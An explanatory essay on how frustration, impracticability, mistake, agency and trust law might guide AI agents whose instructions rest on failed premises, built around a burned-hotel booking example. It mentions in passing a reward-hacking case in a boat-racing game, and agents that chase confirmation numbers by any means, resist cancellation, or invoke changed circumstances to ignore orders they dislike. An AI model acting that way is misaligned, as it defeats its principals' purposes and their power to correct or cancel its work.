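# Frustration and impracticability in contract law as guides for AI systems whose instructions rest on failed premises

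## Why promises bind when circumstances change, and when they stop binding

Frustration and impracticability are rules of contract law under which a court releases someone from a promise because a later event, which lawyers call a supervening event, has destroyed an assumption on which both sides made the agreement. For example, a concert hall burns down before the concert, or a king falls ill before his coronation parade. The promisor (the party who owes a performance) then claims that the promise no longer binds, and the promisee (the party who can demand the performance) disagrees.

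AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, face a similar difficulty. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organization that instructs it, and instructions depend on facts much as contracts do. When such a fact is false, or has ceased to be true, the agent faces a premise failure. It can stop, adapt the task to the actual facts, or ask the principal what to do. Judges have spent centuries deciding whether promises still bind when the facts behind them fail. Their answers may help here, though they were considering two bargaining parties, not an assistant under orders.

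### The strict rule

The common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, starts from the position that a promise binds whatever happens. The classic authority is *Paradine v. Jane*, a 1647 King's Bench decision that arose from the English Civil War. Paradine sued Jane, his tenant, for three years of unpaid rent. Jane answered that Prince Rupert, a German prince and an enemy of the King, had invaded with an army and driven him off the land, so he could not profit from it.

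The court found two technical faults in Jane's answer. It did not account for one quarter's rent, and it did not state that all the soldiers were foreigners, which mattered because Jane could have sued any who were not. But the judges added that he would have owed the rent even if every soldier had been an alien enemy. They distinguished duties that the law imposes from duties that a party takes on by agreement. The law excuses a tenant from a duty it imposed, such as answering for damage to a house, if a storm or an enemy destroys the house. But a tenant who has promised to keep the house in repair must rebuild it even after lightning, "because he might have provided against it by his contract." The court treated rent as a duty of the second kind. The judges also reasoned that a tenant keeps the windfall in a good year, so he must bear the loss in a bad one.

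The rule in *Paradine* lets a landlord plan around a promise that does not dissolve when the tenant has bad luck, and a tenant who wants protection from armies can ask for it and presumably pay for it in the rent. Its weak point is the idea that Jane "might have provided" for the event. Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion*, a chapter in an online collection of teaching materials, compares a contract to an iceberg because the parties make endless assumptions about the world and consciously consider only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody can draft a clause for an event that has not crossed his mind. Jane had also promised to pay money, and an army in his fields did not stop him from paying it, whatever it did to his income. *Paradine* is therefore a poor test of promises that nobody can keep, and the court's own formula bound a promisor to make his promise good only "if he may."

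### The Surrey Music Hall

That harder test came two centuries later, in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863). On 27 May 1861, Caldwell and Bishop agreed to let Taylor and Lewis use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days that summer, at £100 a day, to hold four concerts with day and night fêtes. Caldwell and Bishop were to supply a band, fireworks and other entertainment, while Taylor and Lewis were to engage the singers and keep the entrance money. On 11 June, six days before the first concert, an accidental fire destroyed the hall.

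Taylor and Lewis had by then spent money on printing, advertising and other preparations, and they sued to recover it. The agreement contained no clause about fire. They won a verdict at trial, subject to the full court's ruling on the law. Before the full court, their counsel relied on *Paradine* to argue that the owners had promised the hall without qualification, so they must provide it or pay. Counsel for the owners argued that the last words of the contract, "God's will permitting," governed the whole agreement.

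Mr Justice Blackburn, who gave the court's judgment, did not rest it on those words. He accepted the strict rule that someone who makes a positive promise to do a lawful thing must do it or pay damages, even if unforeseen accidents have made it burdensome or impossible. But he confined that rule to promises that carry no condition, express or implied. A court should imply a condition, he said, when the nature of the contract shows that both sides knew from the start that they could not perform it unless a particular thing still existed when the time came, and that they treated its existence as the foundation of the deal. If neither side guaranteed that the thing would exist, the implied condition releases them both if it perishes before any breach and without the promisor's fault.

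Blackburn supported this with older examples in which no one had written an exception into the promise. If an author dies before finishing a commissioned book, his executors owe nothing. A father who has covenanted that his son will serve a seven-year apprenticeship is not liable if the son dies. A man who borrows a horse and promises to return it is excused if the horse falls ill and dies through no neglect of his. But a ferryman who had promised to carry a horse safely over the water was liable when it drowned, because he had overloaded the boat.

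Blackburn accepted in 1863 that the parties evidently had not thought of a fire, but he argued that people who make such contracts would generally agree to the condition if somebody raised it. *Paradine* (1647) had counted silence against the promisor, who could have spoken up, whereas Blackburn thought silence about something so fundamental was compatible with a term that both sides would have accepted. The danger is that a judge who asks what the parties would have agreed can improve almost any bargain that has turned out badly. Lord Atkin gave that warning in a 1930s case about contracts made by mistake, in a passage that the English Court of Appeal quoted at length in *Great Peace Shipping Ltd. v Tsavliris (International) Ltd* (2002). He would imply a condition only where the new facts make the contract "something different in kind" from the original one.

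The court released both sides. Caldwell and Bishop did not have to provide the hall, and Taylor and Lewis did not have to pay the £400. In legal terms, the owners had an excuse, so their failure to perform was not a breach, and the event discharged the contract, meaning it ended the duties not yet performed. Taylor and Lewis did not get their advertising money back, because release from a promise is different from compensation for money spent in reliance on it.

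How much the case changed the law is disputed. The Court of Appeal called Blackburn's judgment the foundation of the law of frustration, but Catharine MacMillan (2008), in her chapter *Taylor v Caldwell (1863)*, considers its legal significance exaggerated. Her view has some support in the judgment, where Blackburn claimed to be stating existing law. Still, he drew a general principle from scattered rules, such as those on authors who die before finishing a promised book and borrowed horses that die before being returned, and later courts built on that principle.

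### Three doctrines, and an assumption that was never true

*Taylor* is the standard example of impossibility, the older rule, which releases a party when nobody can carry out the performance any longer. The hall was the thing promised, and it was gone. (English lawyers use the word "frustration" for this as well, which causes some confusion.)

Impracticability, an American rule, releases a party when performance has become extremely and unreasonably burdensome, as well as when it is impossible. Suppose that a haulage firm agrees to deliver a generator to a mountain village for $5,000, and a landslide then carries away the only road. A helicopter could deliver the generator for $150,000, so delivery is still possible, but a court might well find it impracticable. If the price of diesel had gone up by a fifth instead, the firm would still have to deliver and would earn less. For sales of goods,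 the rule appears in section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, which requires the failure of a basic assumption. This is a belief about the world, often unstated, on which both sides made the contract.

Frustration of purpose, in the narrow sense, applies when a contract can still be performed, and may cost no more to perform than before, but performance no longer serves its purpose. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had hired a flat on Pall Mall to watch the coronation processions of Edward VII. The King fell ill, and although the flat was still available, there was no procession to watch from it. The lost purpose must be one that both parties understood.

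All three doctrines concern a fact that held when the parties made their contract and failed afterwards. The law treats an assumption that was false all along under a separate doctrine, mistake. The difference can be narrow, as in the King's Bench case *Griffith v. Brymer* (1903). At 11 a.m. on 24 June 1902, Murray Griffith took a room on St James's Street to view the same coronation and paid £100 by cheque. Neither he nor the owner's agents knew that the decision to operate on the King had been made at about 10 a.m. The judge held the contract void, and Griffith got his money back. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Key debates*, a set of notes for law students, attributes the different treatment of the two coronation cases to timing. Under a rule of thumb that Lord Atkin recorded from counsel's argument in the 1930s, a false assumption about the present makes a contract void from the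 start, while a failed assumption about the future ends it from then on.

Sometimes a premise starts to fail before the contract is made and fails fully only afterwards. In a dispute reported in *Estates Gazette* over a property bought for redevelopment, officials had selected the building for a protective list before the contract and put it on the list afterwards. The buyer pleaded both mistake and frustration. The judge remarked that the pleas excluded each other, because mistake depended on the selection and frustration on the listing. According to *Estates Gazette*'s report of the appeal, he rejected both, and the buyer owed the full price.

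An AI agent may not be able to tell whether a premise failed after the instruction was given or was false from the start. A hotel that does not answer could be either. The difference probably still matters, though this is an inference and the cases do not decide it. If a later event caused the failure, the rest of the instruction is as sound as it was when the principal gave it. If the premise was false from the start, that suggests the principal was working from bad information, and the agent has reason to check what else came from the same source.

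### An AI agent and a burned hotel

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to book 40 rooms for a conference at a named hotel, for 3 nights at €180 a room per night. The total is €21,600, within the company's €25,000 budget, but the hotel then burns down.

If the agent has already made the booking, the company and the hotel have an ordinary contract, and *Taylor* applies with little change. The contract was for rooms in one particular building, which fire has destroyed. Unless the booking terms deal with fire, or one side was to blame for it, the hotel need not supply the rooms and the company need not pay for them.

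If the fire comes before the booking, there is no contract to discharge, only an instruction, so contract law applies only by analogy. The case for stopping is strong, because the agent cannot obtain what the principal asked for and should not pay for it. A booking site may go on accepting reservations for a building that has burned, and an agent that treats a confirmation number as success would spend €21,600 and leave the guests without beds.

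*Taylor* does not support switching to another hotel, even if one across the street has 40 rooms at €200, the bill of €24,000 would be inside the budget, and the conference still needs beds. Discharge ends a duty without conferring a new power. The fire freed Caldwell from providing his hall, but nothing in the judgment would have let him move the concerts to another hall and charge £100 a day for it. Nor is a ceiling on spending obviously a permission to choose the hotel. If the instruction had been to find any suitable hotel for under €25,000, the burned one would have been only one option, and the agent should book elsewhere. Blackburn's question of what the parties treated as the foundation distinguishes the two instructions quite well.

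The remaining option is for the agent to ask. It reports the fire, describes the hotel across the street and its price, and waits for renewed authorization, which is a new decision the principal makes knowing the changed facts. Someone else may take the rooms in the meantime. But when the named hotel no longer exists, abandoning the original booking and asking about a substitute seems the best reading of what the company wanted.

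A fire that destroys the building a contract depends on is an easy case, because nobody disputes that the building is gone. Harder cases take more steps. For an AI agent, the first question is whether rules made for bargaining parties suit a system that takes instructions. The next is what the arrangement was for and whether both sides understood that purpose. A court then asks whether the failed assumption was basic to the deal and whether the parties could have foreseen the failure. An AI agent must first notice the failure, a practical problem on which judges have little to offer. The court also asks which side had agreed to carry this kind of loss, and whether the party that wants to be excused caused the event. Courts apply these tests strictly, in part because anyone who regrets a bargain has a motive to find that circumstances have changed. If the claim succeeds, the parties' duties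 may end, with a settlement for what each side has already done, or the performance may be adjusted, or the party may go back to the other for new terms.

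## How far rules for a contracting party apply to an AI under instructions

Whether cases such as *Taylor v. Caldwell* can guide the AI agent in the hotel example depends on how closely an instruction resembles a contract. The main argument that they are alike starts from the fact that nobody can write either one to cover every situation.

### Gaps in contracts and in instructions

Economists call an enforceable agreement a "complete contingent contract" if it specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this idea to explain why AI systems do things that nobody wanted. Real contracts are usually incomplete. People who draft them fail to imagine some events and decide that others are not worth the drafting time, and some facts are too hard to prove to a court. They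 may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or to have a judge fill it. Even a contract that looks complete can have a gap. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 specifies quantity, date and price, but the parties do not mean to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the pea crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules by which designers train some AI systems. OpenAI, for instance, once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace such failures to much the same causes as gaps in contracts and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

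Law and custom outside the document fill many of the gaps in a human contract. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because the employer could charge her for the breakage or fire her, and because she would feel ashamed to break it. Lawyers would say that the contract has an implied term. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Law and custom also limit duties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the worker can expect not to be held to finishing the job if the employer locks her out, which comes close to an excuse.

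They doubt that a fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would be enough. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and then nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods. An AI system would have to predict what the people concerned would condemn in that setting.

The company in the hotel example wrote a request, not a reward function. *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposed viewing the goal that a person gives an AI system as a contract, and *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) applied the idea to a prompt asking a language model to maximize the chance of a minimum comfortable amount of wealth at retirement. Both works attribute the incompleteness of such contracts to the limits of training, which never covers every situation the system will meet in use. The hotel instruction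 is also incomplete for a simpler reason, because the company did not think of a fire.

The argument that instructions have gaps is convincing, but it is less clear that the rules judges use to fill gaps in a contract between two bargaining parties are right for an instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark that machines and designers do not bargain over rewards as people bargain over terms. The court in *Paradine v. Jane* was strict with the tenant because he could have asked for a clause to protect him. That reason does not apply to an AI agent told to book a hotel, because the agent has not negotiated anything.

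### What researchers added in 2026

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. One branch of that research models the relationship between an AI system and the people it serves on legal relationships. The paper's main example is agency law, the law of people who act for others, rather than contract law. Legal agents must follow their principal's instructions and sometimes have to ask for clarification. Kolt and colleagues also note that AI systems are not currently legal actors, so an AI agent cannot literally owe a contractual duty.

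Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are warier of transferring legal rules directly. They argue that AI agents are software and that it makes little sense to manage software through the incentives and penalties that discipline a human. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that achieves the same results. One of their tools is the application programming interface, through which one program requests a service from another. Whoever runs the interface can restrict what an agent does through it. In the hotel example, a payment interface could refuse any charge above €25,000, but this limit would not stop a booking in the burned building, because the person who set it did not know about the fire.

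Technical limits therefore leave some decisions to the agent's own judgment, and Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, offer evidence about how good that judgment might be. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated (typically one about what follows if a stated event occurs), and asked people and language models to predict it. Lay readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while experienced lawyers recovered it 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

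Arbel and Hoffman studied contracts between humans. If their result also holds for instructions, which would need testing, an AI agent could guess fairly reliably what a typical company would want after a fire, but much less reliably what a company with unusual preferences would want. Even if the agent guesses correctly, the company itself has not made the decision.

*Generative Gap Filling* uses *Taylor* only as an example of a court supplying a missing term. A search of preprints found no work that applies frustration or impracticability in detail to AI systems' instructions, but the search did not cover law reviews, where such work may exist. The mapping below is therefore an inference from the law.

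### Promisor, promisee and performance

In the obvious analogy, the AI agent is the promisor, because it has to do something, and the principal is the promisee. Performance is the finished task, and *Taylor* would release the agent from it after the fire.

*Krell v. Henry* fits this mapping poorly because the court released the customer who had agreed to pay for the flat, not the owner who had agreed to supply it. The customer's counterpart is the company, which needs no legal doctrine to release it from its own instruction because it can cancel the instruction.

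Another difficulty is that Caldwell and Bishop needed an excuse because Taylor and Lewis were suing them for money, but nobody can sue an AI agent, and it has no money to pay damages. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human legal agent who spends $150 when authorized to spend only $100 is personally liable for the other $50. If an AI agent overspends by the same amount, its principal or the firm that supplied it bears the loss, whether or not the agent is excused.

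Excuse could still work as a rule for whoever trains or evaluates an AI agent, since they have to decide whether an unfinished task counts as a failure. If the evaluator marks every missing reservation as a failure, even when a fire prevented the booking, training will favor agents that obtain a confirmation number by any means. This use of excuse is an inference, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose something related. They think the penalties outsiders impose on people would be hard to transfer to AI systems, but that a designer could assign a loss to actions a community would judge wrongful.

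A contract also binds both sides, and an instruction does not. Taylor and Lewis could not have called off the concerts in May, without paying, merely because they had lost interest. A principal can do exactly that. The clearest statement of the rule comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American judge-made law called Restatements. Courts often follow them, although they are not statutes. Under section 3.10 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can revoke a legal agent's authority whatever the two of them agreed, and the revocation takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. (There are exceptions, chiefly for powers that someone holds as security for a debt.)

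Courts are reluctant to excuse a party from a contract partly because the other party has relied on the promise. An AI agent does not rely on its instruction in this way, so the principal does not owe it the same protection. An AI agent that resisted cancellation because its instruction was valid would be claiming a right that even a human legal agent does not ordinarily have.

The most serious mismatch is that an excuse permits a party to stop, whereas an AI agent often needs to know whether it may continue. An excused promisor is free to perform anyway. The haulage firm that lost its road can still hire the helicopter for $150,000 to protect its reputation, and collect its $5,000, because the money is its own. An AI agent that did the same would be spending the principal's money. Contract law offers little guidance on whether it may, since a contracting party acts for itself and needs nobody's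 authority to spend its own money.

### When a legal agent's authority runs out

Under the American Law Institute's definition, a legal agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes him to act. Section 2.02 of the Third Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, requires him to read those communications in context, including any circumstances of which he has notice. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott 2015), by the Reporter for the Third Restatement, describes a legal agent as an extension of the principal, who can send new instructions at any time. In deciding how to act, the legal agent must interpret the instructions he has as he reasonably understands the principal would wish. His authority to follow an earlier instruction therefore depends on what he reasonably believes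 the principal wants when he acts.

Agency law has a specific rule for supervening events. Under section 108 of the Second Restatement of Agency (1958), a legal agent's authority ends or is suspended when changed circumstances show that the principal would not consent to the agent continuing. Section 3.09 of the Third Restatement keeps the substance of this rule, under which authority ends when "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent."

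Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a principal who orders a legal agent to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. The legal agent can make the purchase, since the market is open, sellers are willing, and he can pay with the principal's funds. Impossibility therefore does not apply, and a court would rarely treat a price rise alone as impracticability. He should still hold off, because the principal probably had the earlier price in mind.

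This rule has a lower threshold than excuse because it can apply even if nothing has perished and performance has not become extremely burdensome. This makes sense because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than mistakenly releasing a party from a contract. The release deprives the promisee of his bargain, but a principal whose legal agent stops to check can repeat the order. The harm from a pause is not always small (silver may double in price again while the legal agent waits), but it is generally easier to repair than a purchase nobody wanted.

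The contract in *Taylor* ended because the hall burned, and it would have ended even if none of the parties had yet heard the news. A legal agent's authority under section 3.09, by contrast, depends on what the agent should conclude from the circumstances. If an AI agent has no means of learning about the fire, its authority to book arguably continues. If it overlooks a notice of the fire on the hotel's website, the argument for continued authority is weaker, because the agent should have drawn the right conclusion from the notice. How often AI agents draw such conclusions in practice is a separate empirical question.

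A legal agent must also stop when his authority ends, whereas an excused haulier may choose to carry on. Under section 8.09, the agent has a duty to act only within his actual authority.

An agent, whether legal or AI, could misuse this rule by ignoring any order it disliked and claiming that the principal would no longer want it. Section 8.09 partly addresses this risk by also obliging legal agents to comply with lawful instructions. The test concerns the principal's assent, not the wisdom of the order. If a principal knows that the price of silver has doubled and still says "buy", the order stands, however foolish the purchase. Section 3.09 only takes authority away, so a legal agent who should stop buying silver does not gain authority to buy copper just because he thinks the principal would now prefer it.

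An AI agent can still make ordinary adjustments. *AI Agents and the Law* describes implied authority as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If the hotel's website accepts at most 20 rooms per reservation, an AI agent can make two reservations without asking anyone.

If an agent oversteps, the principal may be liable. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes it has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Under section 3.11, apparent authority does not end merely because actual authority has ended. DeMott writes that a principal's consent "continues to lurk" and can later bind him to transactions he would prefer to avoid. A company can therefore still owe the hotel even if its AI agent should have stopped.

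The law occasionally gives an agent authority without the principal's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions one such doctrine, agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances. The traditional example is a ship's master who sells a spoiling cargo because he cannot reach its owner in time. An AI agent would be in a similar position if the hotel burned on the afternoon the guests were due and nobody at the company answered, so there would be some legal analogy for booking 40 beds across the street. But the doctrine is for emergencies in which the principal cannot be reached, so it would not cover an AI agent that can send a message and wait an hour for the reply.

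### Terms that outlive the person who wrote them

A legal agent can ask his principal because the principal is still in charge. A settlor creates a trust by handing property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries under terms the settlor wrote. The settlor is often no longer in charge, and may have been dead for decades by the time those terms stop making sense. DeMott contrasts the legal agent, an extension of the principal, with fiduciaries who serve as substitutes, such as trustees.

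Under section 66 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a court may modify the terms of a trust, or let the trustee depart from them, if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change will further the trust's purposes. The trustee must apply to the court if he knows, or should know, that such circumstances justify changing an administrative term (one about managing the property rather than who receives it) and could cause substantial harm if the term stays as it is. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, gives courts a similar power, which they must use in line with the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. It also lets them change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful.

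The publisher Joseph Pulitzer, for example, forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company behind his newspaper, *The World*. The newspaper later lost so much money that the ban endangered the trust, and in 1931 a New York court allowed a sale.

A trustee usually has wider discretion than a legal agent, yet Pulitzer's trustees still went to a court when the facts changed. An AI agent that has worked for months on standing instructions from a manager who has since left the company is in a position closer to theirs than to that of an agent booking one hotel, but it has no court to petition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether robots will need specialized institutions to resolve ambiguity, and leave the question open. Meanwhile, an organization could name a person to whom its AI agents bring instructions that no longer fit the facts. This proposal is an inference from trust law,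 which does not require such an arrangement.

### Where excuse and authority come apart

Suppose the hotel is still standing and has rooms at €180, but a colleague has already reserved 40 rooms there for the same conference. The AI agent can still book at the same price, so it has no excuse, in the contract sense, for not booking. But if it knows of the colleague's reservation, its authority to book has ended, because the company does not want 80 rooms. If it books anyway, the hotel, which does not know about the mix-up, may well be able to hold the company to a second bill of €21,600.

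Now suppose there is no earlier reservation and the hotel is full. The agent cannot book, and nobody should blame it for that. Its authority is probably intact, though, so if another group cancels the next morning, it can book the rooms without asking again.

Excuse is the right doctrine for the company's dealings with the hotel and a useful analogy for judging afterwards whether the agent failed. The rules on loss of authority are a better guide to what the agent should do next, and trust law is a model for cases where the person who gave the instruction can no longer be asked. The courts' tests for excuse are still useful for these decisions, because an arrangement's purpose and assumptions are evidence of what the principal would still agree to.

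## Frustration of purpose: when the task can be done but its point is gone

When the Surrey Music Hall burned down, nobody could hold a concert in it. English judges faced a harder question after Edward VII fell ill in June 1902, two days before his planned coronation. Customers had hired rooms to watch the procession, and the owners could still provide the rooms. Whether the customers had to pay depended on what both sides had understood the contract to be for. An AI agent needs a similar understanding of its instructions when it can still finish a task that may have lost its point.

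### The flat on Pall Mall

Paul Krell left the country in March 1902 and told his solicitor to let his rooms at 56A Pall Mall, London. On 17 June C. S. Henry saw a notice in the windows offering them for viewing the coronation processions. The housekeeper told him how good the view would be, and he agreed to take the rooms for £75 on 26 and 27 June, during the days but not the nights. On 20 June he paid £25 and promised the other £50 by the 24th. The two letters that formed the contract did not mention the coronation. Early on the 24th, news came that the processions would not take place on those dates. Henry refused to pay the balance, and Krell sued him.

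In *Krell v. Henry*, Krell's counsel argued that the prospect of a procession had given the rooms their market value, and that Henry had bought that prospect along with its risk. Krell had lost the chance to let the rooms to anyone else. If the court excused Henry, counsel said, owners like Krell would in effect insure their customers against disappointment without being paid for it. Henry's counsel argued that only the procession could explain the price, since £75 for two days came to many thousands of pounds a year.

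The Court of Appeal decided for Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams, who gave the main judgment, thought a court should ask three questions in such a case.

To identify the foundation of the contract, he considered both the letters and the circumstances that both parties had recognized, namely the announcement in the window and the housekeeper's offer of the rooms for seeing the procession. He concluded that Krell had given Henry permission to use the rooms for that purpose "and none other". The processions were therefore the foundation of the contract for Krell as much as for Henry.

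Vaughan Williams then asked whether the event had prevented performance. Literally it had not, since Henry could still have used the rooms on both days. But Vaughan Williams held that it had, because the parties had contracted for rooms with a view of a procession. Weiskopf (1996), in *Frustration of Contractual Purpose*, concludes that *Krell* is really a case of impossibility, because the owner could no longer supply what he had promised. That is a fair reading, since the judgment relies on *Taylor v. Caldwell* throughout. But once a court has made the purpose part of the description of the thing sold, losing the purpose will always make performance impossible. Whether the case is called frustration or impossibility, the difficult step is deciding whether the purpose was part of the bargain.

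Finally, he asked whether the parties could reasonably be said to have contemplated the event when they made the contract. He thought not, and saw no reason to expect either of them to guard against the failure of something both took for granted. Lord Justice Romer agreed in the result "with some doubt", because he wondered whether the parties really had no thought of a cancelled procession, and whether Henry had accepted that risk.

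### A cab to Epsom and a boat at Spithead

During the argument in *Krell*, the judges considered a cabman who agrees to drive someone to Epsom on the day of the Derby, a horse race, for £10, well above the usual fare. Vaughan Williams thought the passenger would still have to pay if the race were called off. Any other cab would have done as well, whereas Henry chose the flat for its position on the route. The passenger could also still insist on the journey and tell the driver, "you have nothing to do with the purpose for which I hired the cab". If the King had died before the coronation, Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms. This suggests testing whether a purpose belongs to the contract by asking whether its failure would release the supplier as well as the customer.

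Mr Justice Smith (2019), in *Canary Wharf (BP4) T1 Limited v European Medicines Agency*, explained the cab example by imagining a passenger who goes to Epsom on race day to visit a relative. She pays the same high fare as the racegoers because cabs are scarce. If the race is cancelled, her visit is unaffected, and if the relative is away, she still owes the fare. The driver does not care why anyone is travelling. Smith also considered a fare reduced to match the new conditions. The racegoer would then have no complaint, because his real grievance is that he paid too much. Henry, however, would not have received what he and Krell had bargained about even at a much lower price.

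The distinction is less sharp than these examples suggest. Krell was also profiting from a temporary shortage of something, in his case windows, and he had no personal interest in whether Henry enjoyed the procession. He differs from the cabman because he advertised the view of the procession and sold the rooms as a place to watch it.

*Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903) came before the same three judges. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to the coronation naval review and on a cruise around the fleet. He paid a £50 deposit and refused to pay the balance when the review was cancelled. He lost, even though, as Weiskopf points out, the written contract referred to his purpose and the letters in *Krell* had not. Vaughan Williams accepted that Hutton had two aims, to show people the review and to take them around the fleet, but did not think the review was the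 foundation of the contract.

Two separate reasons support the result. The fleet was still at Spithead, so the boat trip kept much of its value. The venture was also Hutton's own, and he would have kept the profit had the crowds come, so the risk of small crowds was his too. If the warships had sailed away, only the second reason would have remained. Together the cases show that a purpose is shared only if both sides contracted on that basis. Writing it down or telling the other side about it is not enough.

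### The test of "radically different" performance

Blackburn had explained *Taylor* by a condition that both parties would have accepted if asked. English judges later moved away from this explanation because it is often impossible to know how the parties would have answered. In a 1981 case about a warehouse lease, Lord Hailsham admitted that he had "not the least idea" what they would have said.

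The test English courts now use comes from *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956). Builders had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months for a fixed price, but took 22 months, largely because labour was short. The House of Lords held them to the contract. Lord Radcliffe said that frustration occurs when, without either party's default, changed circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". He summed up the complaint of a party who deserves release as "It was not this that I promised to do." The builders could not say that, because they had built the houses they promised, though slowly and at a loss.

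The leading guidance on how courts decide when a difference is radical comes from a dispute about a delayed ship. In July 2003 the tanker *Tasman Spirit* ran aground near Karachi. A salvage company, Tsavliris, hired a small tanker, the *Sea Angel*, for up to 20 days at $13,000 a day to carry oil away from the wreck. She finished on 9 September and had only a three-day voyage left before her return to the owners. The port authority refused to let her leave and demanded the equivalent of about $11 million, which could only have been meant to cover pollution costs. Tsavliris reckoned that only about $16,000 of this related to the *Sea Angel*. By the time she sailed on 26 December, the hire had overrun by about 108 days. Tsavliris, which had stopped paying in September, argued that the delay had frustrated the contract.

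Lord Justice Rix (2007), in *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd*, said that no single factor, such as the ratio of the delay to the length of the hire, decides whether a contract is frustrated. He would consider the contract's terms and context, what both parties knew and assumed (especially about risk), the nature of the event, and what they could reasonably expect of future performance. Added expense or delay is not enough without "a break in identity" between the performance the parties contemplated and the performance now required. He also said that judges should check the result against the demands of justice. Under a hire of this kind, the customer carries the risk of delay, and a finding of frustration would move all of it to the owner.

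The Court of Appeal dismissed Tsavliris's appeal. The trial judge had stressed that salvage work carries the risk of detention and that legal action was available to free the ship. The oil had also left the wreck before the ship was detained, so the delay made the contract expensive but did not defeat its purpose.

### A headquarters in the wrong country

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), a European Union body, agreed in 2011 to take offices at Canary Wharf in London on a 25-year lease. In 2017, after the British vote to leave the Union, it told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. The Union then ordered it to move to Amsterdam. Rent and service charges for the London offices came to about €17.7 million in 2017, and the lease ran until 2039.

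Smith rejected the agency's main argument, which concerned its legal capacity. The agency argued in the alternative that both parties had meant the building to be its headquarters. There was real evidence for this, since the developer had let the agency shape the premises to its needs and wanted it as a leading tenant. Smith accepted that the parties had a common purpose to that extent, but not that they shared the purpose of housing the agency there for 25 years. The parties had provided for the agency's departure, because the lease set out in detail how it could transfer or sublet the whole premises. The agency had also asked for a right to end the lease early and been refused, and it had received generous rent terms for committing to the full period. Outside the lease, the parties' aims differed, because the agency wanted flexibility and a low rent while the landlord wanted a long and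 secure income. In Smith's view, the agency had, in hindsight, paid too high a price.

Smith also found that Brexit was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011. This did not help the agency, because he treated its involuntary departure from the building as the event that mattered, and the lease covered departure for any reason. He acknowledged that such an event can usually be described in several ways. His conclusion depended largely on choosing the broader description, and a judge who had asked whether the parties had provided for Brexit might have found the question closer. The agency lodged an appeal in April 2019, according to Wallace's *Brexit* (2019), a law firm's note.

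American law has a similar rule, worded differently. Under section 265 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, an event ends a party's remaining duties if it substantially frustrates that party's principal purpose without his fault, and if both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The rule does not apply if the contract or the circumstances show that the parties intended otherwise. The official comment, which Weiskopf quotes, describes a change that makes one side's performance "virtually worthless to the other". The purpose must be so central to the contract that, as both sides understand, the transaction would make little sense without it. It is not enough that a party would never have signed without that purpose. Weiskopf's survey suggests that American courts recite this rule far more readily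 than they apply it.

### Finding the purpose of an instruction

These judges were not considering AI agents, so applying their reasoning to agents is inference. The requirement of a shared purpose protects the other party to the contract, whose interests are opposed to the customer's. If the racegoer could cancel whenever his plans failed, the cabman would lose his £10. An AI agent does not rely on its instruction as a cabman relies on a fare, so it needs no such protection when the company's private purpose fails.

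Suppose the racegoer sends an assistant to hire a cab, and on the way the assistant hears that the race has been cancelled. The assistant should not hire one, because under the agency rule on changed circumstances he should conclude that the racegoer would no longer assent. If the racegoer had already hired the cab, the cancellation would be no defense against the driver. A purpose can therefore be too one-sided to release a party from a contract and still be reason enough for an agent not to make the contract. Whether the principal would have given the instruction without the purpose that has now failed seems about the right test for an instruction, though section 265 treats the equivalent test for contracts as too weak.

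To answer that, the agent has to know the purpose. In the hotel example, the company says in its instruction that the rooms are for a conference. If it had given only the hotel, the dates and the number of rooms, the agent could look for the equivalent of Krell's window announcement. A calendar entry for a conference on the same dates, or a guest list with 40 names, would be good evidence. If the company books the same hotel for its conference every spring, the purpose is fairly clear, but if it also holds training courses there, the agent should be less sure. English judges ignore earlier negotiations when they interpret a contract, yet Smith thought that such negotiations could be relevant to frustration. An agent has even less reason to confine itself to the words of its instruction.

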